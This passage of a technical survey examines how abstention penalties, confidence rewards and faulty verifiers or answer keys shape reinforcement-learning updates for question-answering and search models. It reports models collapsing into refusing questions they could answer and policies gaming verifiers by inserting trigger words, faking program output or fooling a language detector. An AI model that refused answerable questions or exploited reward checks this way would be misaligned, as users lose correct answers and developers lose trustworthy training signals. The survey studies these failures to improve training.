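False negatives therefore lead the model to abstain too often, and false positives make it more likely to guess. The effect of false negatives grows with the penalty. At c = 3, a verifier that rejects a quarter of right answers and accepts no wrong ones raises the threshold to 1, so answering is never better than abstaining. At c = 9, rejecting a tenth of right answers has the same effect.

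A designer who knows the error rates can compensate by choosing c so that c/(1 + c) = f + Jt. With 20% false negatives and a target of 0.5, this gives c = 2/3. But error rates differ between questions. Exact match rejects more correct answers when a fact can be written in several ways, so the policy may learn to abstain on those questions instead of the ones it is likely to get wrong.

### How GRPO can erase the penalty

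GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If six of eight rollouts abstain and two are wrong, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and each abstention gets +0.58, whether the penalty c is 1 or 9. The advantages depend on c only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

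The distortion is worst when the policy seldom answers. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that when only one response in a group gives an answer and the rest abstain, its advantage is the same size whether it is right or wrong (±2.65 in a group of eight). The threshold then becomes 0.5 for every value of c.

Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this. RLEC, a method by He and colleagues, does so and states the required accuracy t in the prompt. The penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t) times the reward for a right one, which keeps the threshold at t. RLEC gradually scales down both the reward and the penalty during training, most strongly when t is high, so that large penalties don't destabilise training. When He and colleagues restored the division, the policy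 abstained about equally often at every value of t.

### TruthRL's three-valued reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the simplest penalty, c = 1, which sets the threshold at 0.5. They trained two models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and compared this reward with a binary one that gave −1 to everything except a right answer. The table shows average percentages over CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

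| Policy | Binary: right | Binary: wrong | Binary: abstained | Three-valued: right | Three-valued: wrong | Three-valued: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no retrieval | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no retrieval | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |

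The three-valued reward lowered the share of wrong answers by 29 to 58 percentage points and the share of right answers by 6 to 10. Because these tests allowed abstention, they can't show whether the policy had lost the ability to give those right answers or was abstaining when it could still give them. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 83.0% before training to 84.6% after, but this shows only that the policy kept its arithmetic ability.

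Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using the Llama policy with retrieval. On CRAG, rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 led to abstention rates of 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7%, in the order that the threshold formula predicts. Wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%, while correct answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then 50.5%.

The paper recommends a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gave the highest score. But that score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same rule as the training reward. If the score also gave 0.5 for each abstention, the policy trained with +0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2. The right value depends on how much an abstention hurts the user.

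### Paying an abstention as much as a right answer

The binary retrieval-augmented reward is 0 if the documents contradict the response and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a right answer. An uncertain answer therefore never has a higher expected reward than an abstention. Only the KL penalty prevents the policy from refusing every question, by keeping it close to a model that rarely abstained.

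Chen, Asai and colleagues tested this on PopQA and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They ran each test once with abstention allowed and once with an instruction to make a best guess. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Policy and test | Wrong, abstention allowed: before | After | Right, forced to guess: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 71.2 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
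| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 50.0 | 28.3 | 48.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, PopQA | 82.2 | 46.6 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 55.1 | 37.3 | 44.2 | 42.6 |

Forced accuracy fell in only one of the four cases, by 1.6 points, which could be chance on a test with a few hundred questions. The policies had mostly learned to withhold doubtful answers without losing knowledge. The abstract's "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" are drops in percentage points. Relative to the 8-billion-parameter model's starting rates, wrong answers fell by 62% and 43%.

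That policy abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It therefore still answered many questions that it was more likely to get wrong than right, even though the reward favoured abstaining.

### Refusing questions the policy can answer

Training can also teach a model to refuse questions it can answer. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a wrong-answer penalty on a mix of TriviaQA and PopQA questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. The model's first token had to be either "answer" or "refuse". On 500 questions that it answered well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time.

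The hard questions caused this, because abstaining on them earns more reward than answering. The policy uses the same weights for all questions, so it starts abstaining on easy ones too. Once it rarely answers, it earns few rewards that could reverse the change, and the pull of the KL penalty weakens by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter policy collapsed as quickly but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

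TruthRL did not collapse like this. Che and colleagues suggest that answering every question may not lose points on data such as TruthRL's, especially with retrieval. This fits the runs with retrieval, where both untrained models gave more right than wrong answers on CRAG. Without retrieval, both gave more wrong than right answers, yet the trained policies still answered at least a third of the questions. The difference may be due to TruthRL's policies abstaining in free text, which Che and colleagues did not test.

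### Rewarding stated confidence

The policy can instead answer every question and state a confidence k between 0 and 1, leaving the decision to abstain until after training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

$$R = y - (y - k)^2$$

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*. It is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the policy gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. With k = q, the expected reward is q − q(1 − q) = q². This grows with q, so the policy also gains by choosing its likeliest answer.

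The reward above is twice the average of a threshold-based abstention reward over all thresholds. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one earns −t, and an abstention earns 0, which again makes t the threshold. A policy with confidence k answers whenever t is below k. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns k − k²/2 and a wrong one earns −k²/2. Doubling these gives the original rewards, 1 − (1 − k)² and −k². Training on stated confidence therefore prepares the policy for every threshold at once.

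The balance between the two terms matters. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions after removing two source paragraphs at random. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
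| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If the reward is the Brier score alone, an answer that is sure to be wrong gets a perfect score when given with zero confidence. If the reward is correctness minus twice the Brier penalty, a model that has probability q of being correct and reports it honestly gets q − 2q(1 − q) on average, which is negative whenever q is below 0.5. On these hard questions, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a higher reward, 0, and some of the trained policy's responses were "Unknown" with confidence 0.

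With equal weights, accuracy fell only slightly in the larger experiment by Damani and colleagues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer each one. The model always had to answer, and it was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 63.0% after training on correctness alone. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets it fell from 0.46 to 0.21, so the model's confidence was less reliable on unfamiliar questions.

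RLEC, which states the threshold in the prompt, also kept most of its accuracy when the threshold was 0, meaning the model should answer every question. Pooled over eight benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 57.4% and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 64.1%, compared with 58.2% and 64.0% for ordinary training. On HotpotQA, RLEC lost about 2 points at both sizes. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the smaller model's abstentions from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%, which is below the 90% requested.

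RLEC was weakest on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the larger RLEC policy fell short of the requested accuracy by 0.368 on average, hardly better than the 0.372 after ordinary training. Its utility score improved, apparently because it answered fewer questions, but it was not much better at choosing the ones it could answer correctly.

Che and colleagues recommend the confidence approach to fix collapse. They doubled the weight on correctness and read the confidence from the model's internal state instead of its text. In their runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions above the answering threshold rose from 47% to about 80%.

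Verifier errors distort stated confidence too, because the policy learns to state the chance that the verifier accepts its answer, f + Jq, instead of q, the chance that the answer is right. If the verifier rejects 20% of right answers, a policy that is certain should state 0.8. A designer who measures the error rates can convert the stated value back to q at deployment, without retraining.

A single abstention or confidence value is too coarse for a long answer that mixes known and doubtful facts. Luo and colleagues used supervised training, with labels from retrieved evidence, to teach models to mark each reasoning step as reliable or not and to leave unreliable content out of the final answer. For Qwen3-8B, the combined score for precision and coverage rose from 65.6 to 69.1, whereas training it to abstain cut the score to 30.2. A complete refusal scores zero on this metric, which explains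 some of that drop.

### Whose ignorance counts

Suppose the policy learned in earlier training that Baker was mayor of Northwick, but the corpus lacks the council minutes that record this. "I don't know" is the right response if the system has to answer from its documents, but an unnecessary refusal if the user only wants the mayor's name. According to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), retrieval researchers usually label a question unknown when the retrieved text lacks the answer.

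A model trained to abstain under one definition of ignorance can score poorly under another. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that accepts answers from either the documents or the model's own knowledge, tested two Trust-Align models, which had learned to abstain whenever the documents did not state the answer. Their accuracy was 22.7% and 24.5%, compared with 49.1% and 57.9% for the models they started from.

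When the corpus contains the minutes but the search misses them, an abstention reflects a poor query, and rewarding it can teach the policy to give up early. *REIN* (2026) partly addresses this by penalising abstentions on any question that at least one rollout in the group answers correctly.

This test sets a low bar for knowledge, though. With eight rollouts, a question the policy answers correctly 10% of the time counts as known 57% of the time, even though a threshold of 0.5 would favour abstaining.

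Before training, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and labeled the question unknown if none was correct. On those questions, "I don't know" earned +1 and any other response earned −1, even a correct one. Adding these labels to the three-valued reward lowered the average score from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the policy's knowledge changed. *KARL* (2026) instead re-estimates what the policy knows from its current rollouts.

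### Labels or confidence

Another approach adds questions labelled unanswerable to the training set and rewards refusals on them. If a refusal earns 1 on those questions and 0 on the rest, the policy gains by refusing whenever a question is more likely to be labelled unanswerable than the policy is to answer it correctly. When nothing in the question or the search results indicates the label, the share of unanswerable questions in the training set is the threshold below which the policy's chance of answering correctly is too low to justify an attempt. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) varied this share for search agents trained with reinforcement learning and averaged the results over three benchmarks.

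| Unanswerable training questions | Accuracy | Refusals | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% | 0.5% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 57.8% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 52.2% | 58.8% |

A share of 10% helped slightly. Raising the share from 20% to 30% increased refusals by 23 points and reduced right answers by 12 points, so about half of the extra refusals replaced a right answer.

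The labels can also be wrong. A designer might label a question unanswerable after removing the marked paragraph, but another passage may contain the same fact, as the MuSiQue audit found.

Rewarding stated confidence requires a verdict on each answer, but no labels showing which questions the documents can answer. It also lets developers choose the confidence threshold at deployment, so it is the better default when any correct answer is welcome. But low confidence doesn't tell the user whether the documents lack the answer or the policy failed to find it. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a policy without enough information should say so with full confidence or guess with almost no confidence. Grading a guess can't verify that the answer is missing from the corpus. A system that must tell users when an answer is missing therefore still needs labelled questions, preferably ones that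 someone has checked against the whole corpus.

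## How errors in the source reach the model's updates

A reward can discourage guessing only if it scores the guesses correctly. When the reference answer is false, the reward discourages right answers instead of wrong ones. The damage depends on both how many reference answers are wrong and how often the policy makes the same mistakes as the reference answers.

### One wrong reference answer

Baker was mayor of Northwick throughout 1987, but the stored answer, copied from the local history, is "Adams". Suppose five of eight rollouts answer Baker, one answers Adams and two give other names. Exact match rewards only the Adams rollout, so the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331.

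| Answer | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker (true) | 5 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Adams (stored) | 1 | 1 | +2.65 |
| Other names | 2 | 0 | −0.38 |

The update makes every token in the Adams rollout more likely, including those in the query that found the local history. It penalizes each Baker rollout exactly as much as a rollout that gives an arbitrary name. If two rollouts answer Adams on the next visit to the question, each gets an advantage of +1.73. This is smaller per rollout, but the total across the Adams rollouts grows from 2.65 to 3.46. The total peaks at 4, when half the rollouts give the false answer.

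If no rollout gives the reference answer, Adams, all eight rewards are zero and the question causes no update. If the policy answers Adams with probability a, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts does so is 1 − (1 − a)⁸, which is 0.8% for a = 0.001, 8% for a = 0.01 and 57% for a = 0.1. A nonsensical reference answer, such as a year for a "where" question, therefore mostly just wastes the question. A common misconception is more likely to change the model, and policies probably share many misconceptions with their sources because they learned from much of the same web text.

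A penalty for wrong answers removes some of this protection. Suppose an answer marked wrong gets −1 and "I don't know" gets 0, and five rollouts give the correct answer, Baker, while three abstain. Although no rollout gives the false answer, each Baker rollout gets an advantage of −0.77 and each abstention gets +1.29, so the policy learns to withhold a fact it had right.

### Questions without evidence

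The most direct evidence on faults in a source concerns missing documents rather than false ones. Zhao and colleagues compared the supporting documents marked in HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA with the 2018 Wikipedia corpus that Search-R1 and many later systems use, and found that the corpus lacked 295,331 of these documents. Of the 9,000 questions in their training set, 3,321 had marked evidence that no search could retrieve.

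These questions might seem harmless, because a policy that can't find the evidence should fail every time and produce no update. With eight rollouts per question and the exact-match reward, this is what happened:

| Result for the question | Questions | Update? |
|---|---|---|
| No rollout was right | 1,624 | no |
| Some rollouts were right | 866 | yes |
| All eight rollouts were right | 831 | no |

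The other three training methods in the study produced similar numbers of mixed groups, with 890 for GiGPO, 698 for IGPO and 859 for Tree-GRPO. Almost a tenth of the training set therefore contributed to the policy's updates even though the policy could not read the evidence marked for those questions.

The rewarded answers in those 866 groups matched the reference answers, so most were presumably true. The problem is that the updates reinforce or discourage searches according to whether the model recalled the answer. If two rollouts search equally well and neither finds the evidence, the one that recalls the answer gets a positive advantage and the one that can't gets a negative one. Zhao and colleagues attribute the correct answers largely to memory. Some may instead have come from unmarked passages that contained the same fact. The MuSiQue audit found such passages for 15% of the hops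 whose marked paragraph the search had missed.

They then added the missing documents and retrained Qwen3-8B with each method on both versions of the corpus. The table shows the average exact match across five datasets, in percent.

| Method | Trained on 2018 corpus, tested on repaired | Trained and tested on repaired | Gain | Gain when tested on 2018 corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 43.7 | 49.5 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
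| GiGPO | 44.1 | 47.2 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| IGPO | 43.7 | 49.1 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6 | 44.6 | 2.1 | −0.2 |

Training on the repaired corpus raised scores by 2 to 6 points when the test also used that corpus. When the test used the old corpus, policies gained less, and Tree-GRPO gained nothing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the corpus mattered more than the method, but the average gain of 4.1 points is slightly smaller than the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst methods on the repaired corpus. The gain is still large for a change that leaves the reward untouched.

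Removing the 3,321 questions and training on both corpora again shrank the gap to between 0.2 and 1.0 points. The paper's two tables of these results differ on which corpus scored higher, but the gap is small either way. The missing evidence therefore explains the loss better than any other difference between the corpora.

Removing the affected questions recovered only part of the loss. Averaged over the four methods, accuracy was 43.5% with the incomplete corpus, about 45.9% without the affected questions and 47.6% with the repaired corpus. The gain from removing the questions may come from avoiding misleading updates. The further gain from repairing the corpus probably comes from having 3,321 more usable questions, although the runs without them were also shorter. Finding the missing documents is better than deleting the affected questions, though deleting them is a reasonable fix that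 takes less work.

It's less clear that the incomplete corpus taught policies to search less. On the repaired test corpus, policies trained on the incomplete one searched less with GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO, but more with the outcome reward (2.23 searches per question instead of 1.72).

### Why random errors scale the signal by J

A larger group of experiments leaves the source alone and puts errors into the verdicts. Their starting point is a short calculation.

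As in the abstention calculation, the verifier rejects a share n of right answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones, and J = 1 − n − f. Suppose its errors are *random*, meaning that they depend on nothing except whether the answer is right. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

$$E[r \mid y] = f + Jy$$

If the policy is right with probability q, the mean reward over many rollouts is m = f + Jq. Subtracting this mean leaves

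$$\text{right: } J(1-q), \qquad \text{wrong: } -Jq$$

A perfect verifier would give 1 − q and −q. The errors multiply both values by J, and the constant f cancels. With 20% false negatives and 10% false positives, J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the average signal has the same direction but is 70% as strong.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which errors change too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives that, in a large group, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers becomes J/√(m(1 − m)). The table shows this gap as a share of the gap a perfect verifier would give, with J at 0.6 in every row.

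| Verifier errors | Policy right 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 40% of right answers | 76% | 65% | 36% |
| Accepts 40% of wrong answers | 36% | 65% | 76% |
| Rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones | 41% | 60% | 41% |

On hard questions, false positives weaken the signal much more than false negatives do, because nearly all the answers are wrong, so most of the rewards are undeserved. On easy questions, the reverse is true. The survey by Gupta and Joshi reports a result from Rad and colleagues that fits this. On a coding task where clean training scored only 20.8, training with J at 0.3 scored 16.0 when the errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6 when they were mostly false positives.

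The sign of J determines the direction of learning. Rad and colleagues treat each question as a contest between right and wrong answers, in which the share of wrong answers p changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers die out if J is positive, take over if it's negative, and drift if it's zero. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python for two epochs (passes through the data), validation accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J.

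In the "rate, not fate" result, random errors with a positive J slow learning without changing where it ends. This assumes unlimited training and a policy that sometimes produces a right answer. The share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t with them. A run with a fixed budget can therefore finish with lower accuracy, as both noisy runs above did.

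### Random flips in practice

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much random error training tolerates. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems from a dataset called MBPP, with three unit tests each, and deliberately flipped test results. In their main experiment they flipped every result in a group at once with probability p. A full flip turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses every advantage A, so the expected advantage is

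$$(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$$

Here 1 − 2p is J, since the flip makes both error rates equal to p.

Without flips, the average of two late evaluations was 0.890. It stayed within 1 point of that at flip rates up to 20%, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so any loss at that rate is probably small, but the evidence doesn't rule one out.

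At the same error rate, flipping individual rollouts or tests within a group did more harm than flipping whole groups. With 10% errors, the final score was 0.883 for whole groups, 0.863 for individual rollouts and 0.852 for individual tests. Flipping a whole group only reverses its ranking, while individual flips scramble the ranking and also change the standard deviation. The two lower scores each come from only two seeds.

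Plesner and colleagues redrew the random flips each time the policy visited a problem. At a flip rate of 20%, ten visits to a problem produce about eight updates in the right direction and two in the wrong one. A false reference answer for the mayor question makes all ten updates go in the wrong direction. Training that tolerates 20% random flips may therefore not tolerate an answer key with 20% wrong answers. Plesner and colleagues say that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

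They also replaced the unit tests with language-model judges that predicted the test results. The best validation reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for the real tests. The judges differed in both the number and the pattern of their errors, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the number from that of the pattern.

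### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

An error is *systematic* if it depends on some property of the response, such as its wording or format. The policy can then learn to favor or avoid responses with that property, which changes the error rate during training.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to a verifier for decimal arithmetic, where the true answer can always be computed. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. Error-free rewards raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%.

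Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected right answers that used a common mathematical format, the models dropped the format and then learned normally. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Both models improved after Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo misled the language detector by inserting repeated English words.

Systematic false positives did more lasting damage. In one pair of experiments, the verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen word:

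- With "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Accuracy rose and then levelled off below the clean result, because nearly every response already earned the reward.
- With "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. No program ran, so the final number was arbitrary, and accuracy collapsed to nearly zero.

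Gupta and Joshi give final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a verifier without errors.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger. It's positive if those responses are right more often than the others. They tested many three-token phrases as triggers. Frequent phrases led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative value usually faded before they did harm.

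The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. When the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the true sum, training plateaued. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true sum lowered the initial false positive rate but made the result worse, especially for OLMo, probably because a one-sided tolerance pushes answers steadily in one direction.

Using a correct verifier on every tenth step largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

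A source can contain triggers too. If many reference answers come from local histories, the habit of believing local histories earns reward. This habit's conditional advantage depends on how often local histories are right compared with the other pages the policy could have used. The arithmetic results suggest, but can't confirm, that a usually reliable type of source would stop improvement early rather than cause a collapse.

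### Labels that stay wrong

Each arithmetic question in that study appeared only once, but training usually repeats a dataset of factual questions several times with the same reference answers. Two studies with persistent errors are closer to this situation, and their results differ.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems labelled with wrong answers the model had given earlier. Previous work had reported that such labels did little harm, but 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels in its dataset, mentioned earlier, were correct. Zhu and Kang removed the problems with correct labels and kept 12,769.

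After three epochs, accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct labels, and no better than when the reward checked only that the answer was in a box. Even 10% wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. But the average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers. Zhu and Kang call this a *confirmation bias loop*. It is the Adams case repeated across a whole dataset. A high training reward can mean that the policy and the answer key share the same errors.

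Another of their experiments suggests that errors can do harm even when the model doesn't share them. Training on random labels, which the model had no special tendency to produce, left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This may be because, when no label is right, updates come only from chance matches. In a group of 16 answers, a single match gets an advantage of +3.87, and there are no correctly labeled questions to counteract it. A few nonsensical labels in a mostly correct dataset should do much less harm.

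Zhu and Kang also studied human errors, using the sample of database questions in which 62% had annotation errors. The sample contained 600 training questions from the BIRD dataset, each with a stored query that is supposed to return the answer. They corrected the errors and then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, for ten epochs on the original or the corrected version. Models trained on the original scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a corrected test set. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a faulty factual answer key, because the errors arose naturally, stayed the same throughout training and concerned answers held in a source. But 62% is a very high error rate, and the experiment did not vary it.

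Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found much less harm from another kind of persistent error. The original MBPP tests accept the same wrong programs every time. Zhang trained 1.5-billion-parameter models for 400 steps on the same 250 tasks, some with these tests and others with a far larger set. Over five seeds, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points on held-out tasks. A recheck of the 2,821 apparently undeserved rewards found that 47.57% went to code that was definitely wrong. The rest included programs that the larger set had rejected only because of a quirk in its tests.

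The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, so Zhang suggests that training selected existing mistakes rather than producing new exploits. Larger models or longer runs might behave differently.

### What carries over to factual questions

Calculating J separately for each question helps reconcile these results. A lenient test suite accepts all or nearly all right programs and some wrong ones, so J for a task is usually positive and the update still favours right programs on average. In the first mayor example, exact match rewards none of the five right answers and one of the three wrong ones. J for that question is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, so the average update favours wrong answers.

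An overall J can hide this. Suppose the policy gives five right and three wrong answers to every question, and 10% of the questions have the same fault as the mayor question. The verifier then accepts 90% of right answers and 3.3% of wrong ones, so J is about 0.87. The theory for random errors would predict slightly slower learning. That is probably what happens to the policy's general ability, but the policy learns the error on the faulty questions.

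| Study | Task | Fault in the reward | Same fault on every visit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | code | random flips of whole groups | no | small loss up to 30% |
| Egashira and colleagues | arithmetic | accepts a trigger word | one visit per question, same trigger throughout | plateau or collapse |
| Zhang | code | accepts some wrong programs | yes | inflated reward, little effect on ability |
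| Zhu and Kang | mathematics | stores the model's own mistakes | yes | 8.5 to 10 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | database queries | stores human errors | yes | 5.7 to 12.1 points lower |

Correct questions can also make up for wrong ones more easily in mathematics than in learning facts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without errors, though a Llama model collapsed at 30%. The correctly rewarded questions presumably taught Qwen methods that also worked on the others. But a model can't learn that Baker was mayor of Northwick from questions about other towns. Search skills, like mathematical methods, apply across questions, so they may survive scattered errors in the answer key better than individual facts do.

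### Stale answers and stale documents

A reference answer and the pages that the policy searches can both be out of date. Suppose Northwick has elected a new mayor and a question asks who the mayor is now.

| Reference answer | Searchable pages | What exact match encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Former mayor | Current | Recalling the old answer or preferring old pages |
| New mayor | Out of date | Answering from memory instead of trusting the search |
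| Former mayor | Out of date | Searching faithfully, with an outdated result |

The second row resembles the missing-document study because the corpus again lacks the information required for a right answer. In the third row, nothing in the training data would reveal a problem, because the policy's answer matches both the pages and the answer key.

The error in the first row can teach the model a habit that spreads to other questions. Suppose 90 of 100 questions concern facts that never change, and the reference answers to the other ten are out of date. A policy that relies on old pages can match all 100 reference answers, while one that relies on current pages matches only 90. The 90 questions about unchanging facts don't counteract the preference for old pages, because old and new pages agree on them. Adding more such questions would therefore make the answer key look more accurate without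 removing the incentive to rely on old pages.

None of the training experiments above varied the age of the answers or documents, so they can't show how strong this effect is. A simple experiment with dated questions could train one policy on the answers for 2018 and another on the current ones, then test both on facts that changed and facts that did not.

### Documents that disagree

When two documents conflict, a reward based on a reference answer treats one of them as right. For example, if a local history gives the name "Adams", the council minutes give a different name, and the reference answer is "Adams", the reward favors rollouts that rely on the local history. Across many questions, the policy can learn which type of document the reference answers usually match. This is useful if the people who wrote those answers chose their sources carefully.

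A verifier that retrieves its own evidence has no fixed answer to check against, so its verdict depends on what it finds. Suppose every rollout answers Baker or Adams and, regardless of the answer, the verifier finds only the minutes for 60% of rollouts and only the history for the rest. It accepts 60% of Baker answers and 40% of Adams answers, so J is 0.2 and the average update only weakly favours Baker. If a fixed search always returns only the history, J is −1 and every group containing both answers favours Adams.

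If the verifier is given both documents, Baker and Adams earn the same reward, so the update no longer favors the wrong answer but doesn't favor the right one either. A check for support accepts both answers because each has a document behind it, while a check for contradiction rejects both. To reward Baker more than Adams, the verifier needs a rule about which document to trust, such as ranking official minutes above later histories.

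None of the studies described here planted conflicting documents during training and measured which source the policy came to rely on. REALHOP, the dataset with invented facts and competing sentences, could supply material for such an experiment, though its competing sentences don't give a different answer to the question.

### False pages in live search

A policy that searches the web retrieves pages that nobody has selected beforehand. *Careful Queries, Credible Results* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents WebFilter, which trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to narrow its Google searches by site or date. In the paper's motivating example, a plain query for California's minimum wage returns a 2021 article that gives $14 an hour, while a query limited to recent pages returns an official page from 2025 that gives $16.

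The reward for a correctly formatted response is

$$R = 0.4z + 0.2c + 0.4F_1$$

where F₁ is the token F1 score. A judge sets z to 1 if the answer is right, and c to 1 if search operators such as a site or date limit helped the retrieval. If this total is zero but a query contained an operator, the response earns 0.1. A badly formatted response earns −1.

The share of queries with an operator rose from under 10% to over 75%. Average judge-scored accuracy across six datasets was 59.4% without the two search-related rewards, 61.4% with only the reward for using operators, and 64.1% with both. The full method scored 0.4 to 1.5 points higher than DeepResearcher, an earlier policy trained on live search.

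These results show that a reward can teach a policy to write more selective queries, but not that the policy learned to recognise false information. Dai and colleagues did not plant any false pages or measure how many the policy read. Their example of misleading information is a search for the astronomer Robert Jonckheere that also returns a page about a psychologist called Aimable Robert Jonckheere. Both pages could be accurate, and the policy only had to work out which man the question meant.

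The bonus for operators also rewards selective searches, whether or not the sources are reliable. The paper's diagram gives 0.1 to a rollout that looks for the Eiffel Tower on Chinese government sites and then answers "Roma". Training uses groups of 16 rollouts. If all 16 answers were wrong and only one rollout got this bonus, its advantage would be +3.87. The reference answer still determines what counts as a good search. If it were "Adams", the policy would get more reward for limiting its search to the site that hosts the local history.

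### When the policy and the verifier read the same page

An error is hardest to detect when the policy and the verifier get it from the same page. Suppose seven of eight rollouts find the local history and answer Adams, while the eighth answers Baker from memory. The verifier searches the same corpus, finds the local history and accepts Adams. Each Adams rollout gets an advantage of +0.38, and the Baker rollout, the only correct one, gets −2.65. Once all eight rollouts answer Adams, the average reward is 1 and the updates stop. The training log then looks the same as it would for a question the policy had learned to answer correctly.

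Many of the rewards described earlier let errors in the source reach the model's updates. CaRR judges intermediate statements only against the pages the policy cites. DR Tulu adds rubric items based on the rollouts' search results, so a false claim on a page that several rollouts found could become a requirement for the whole group.

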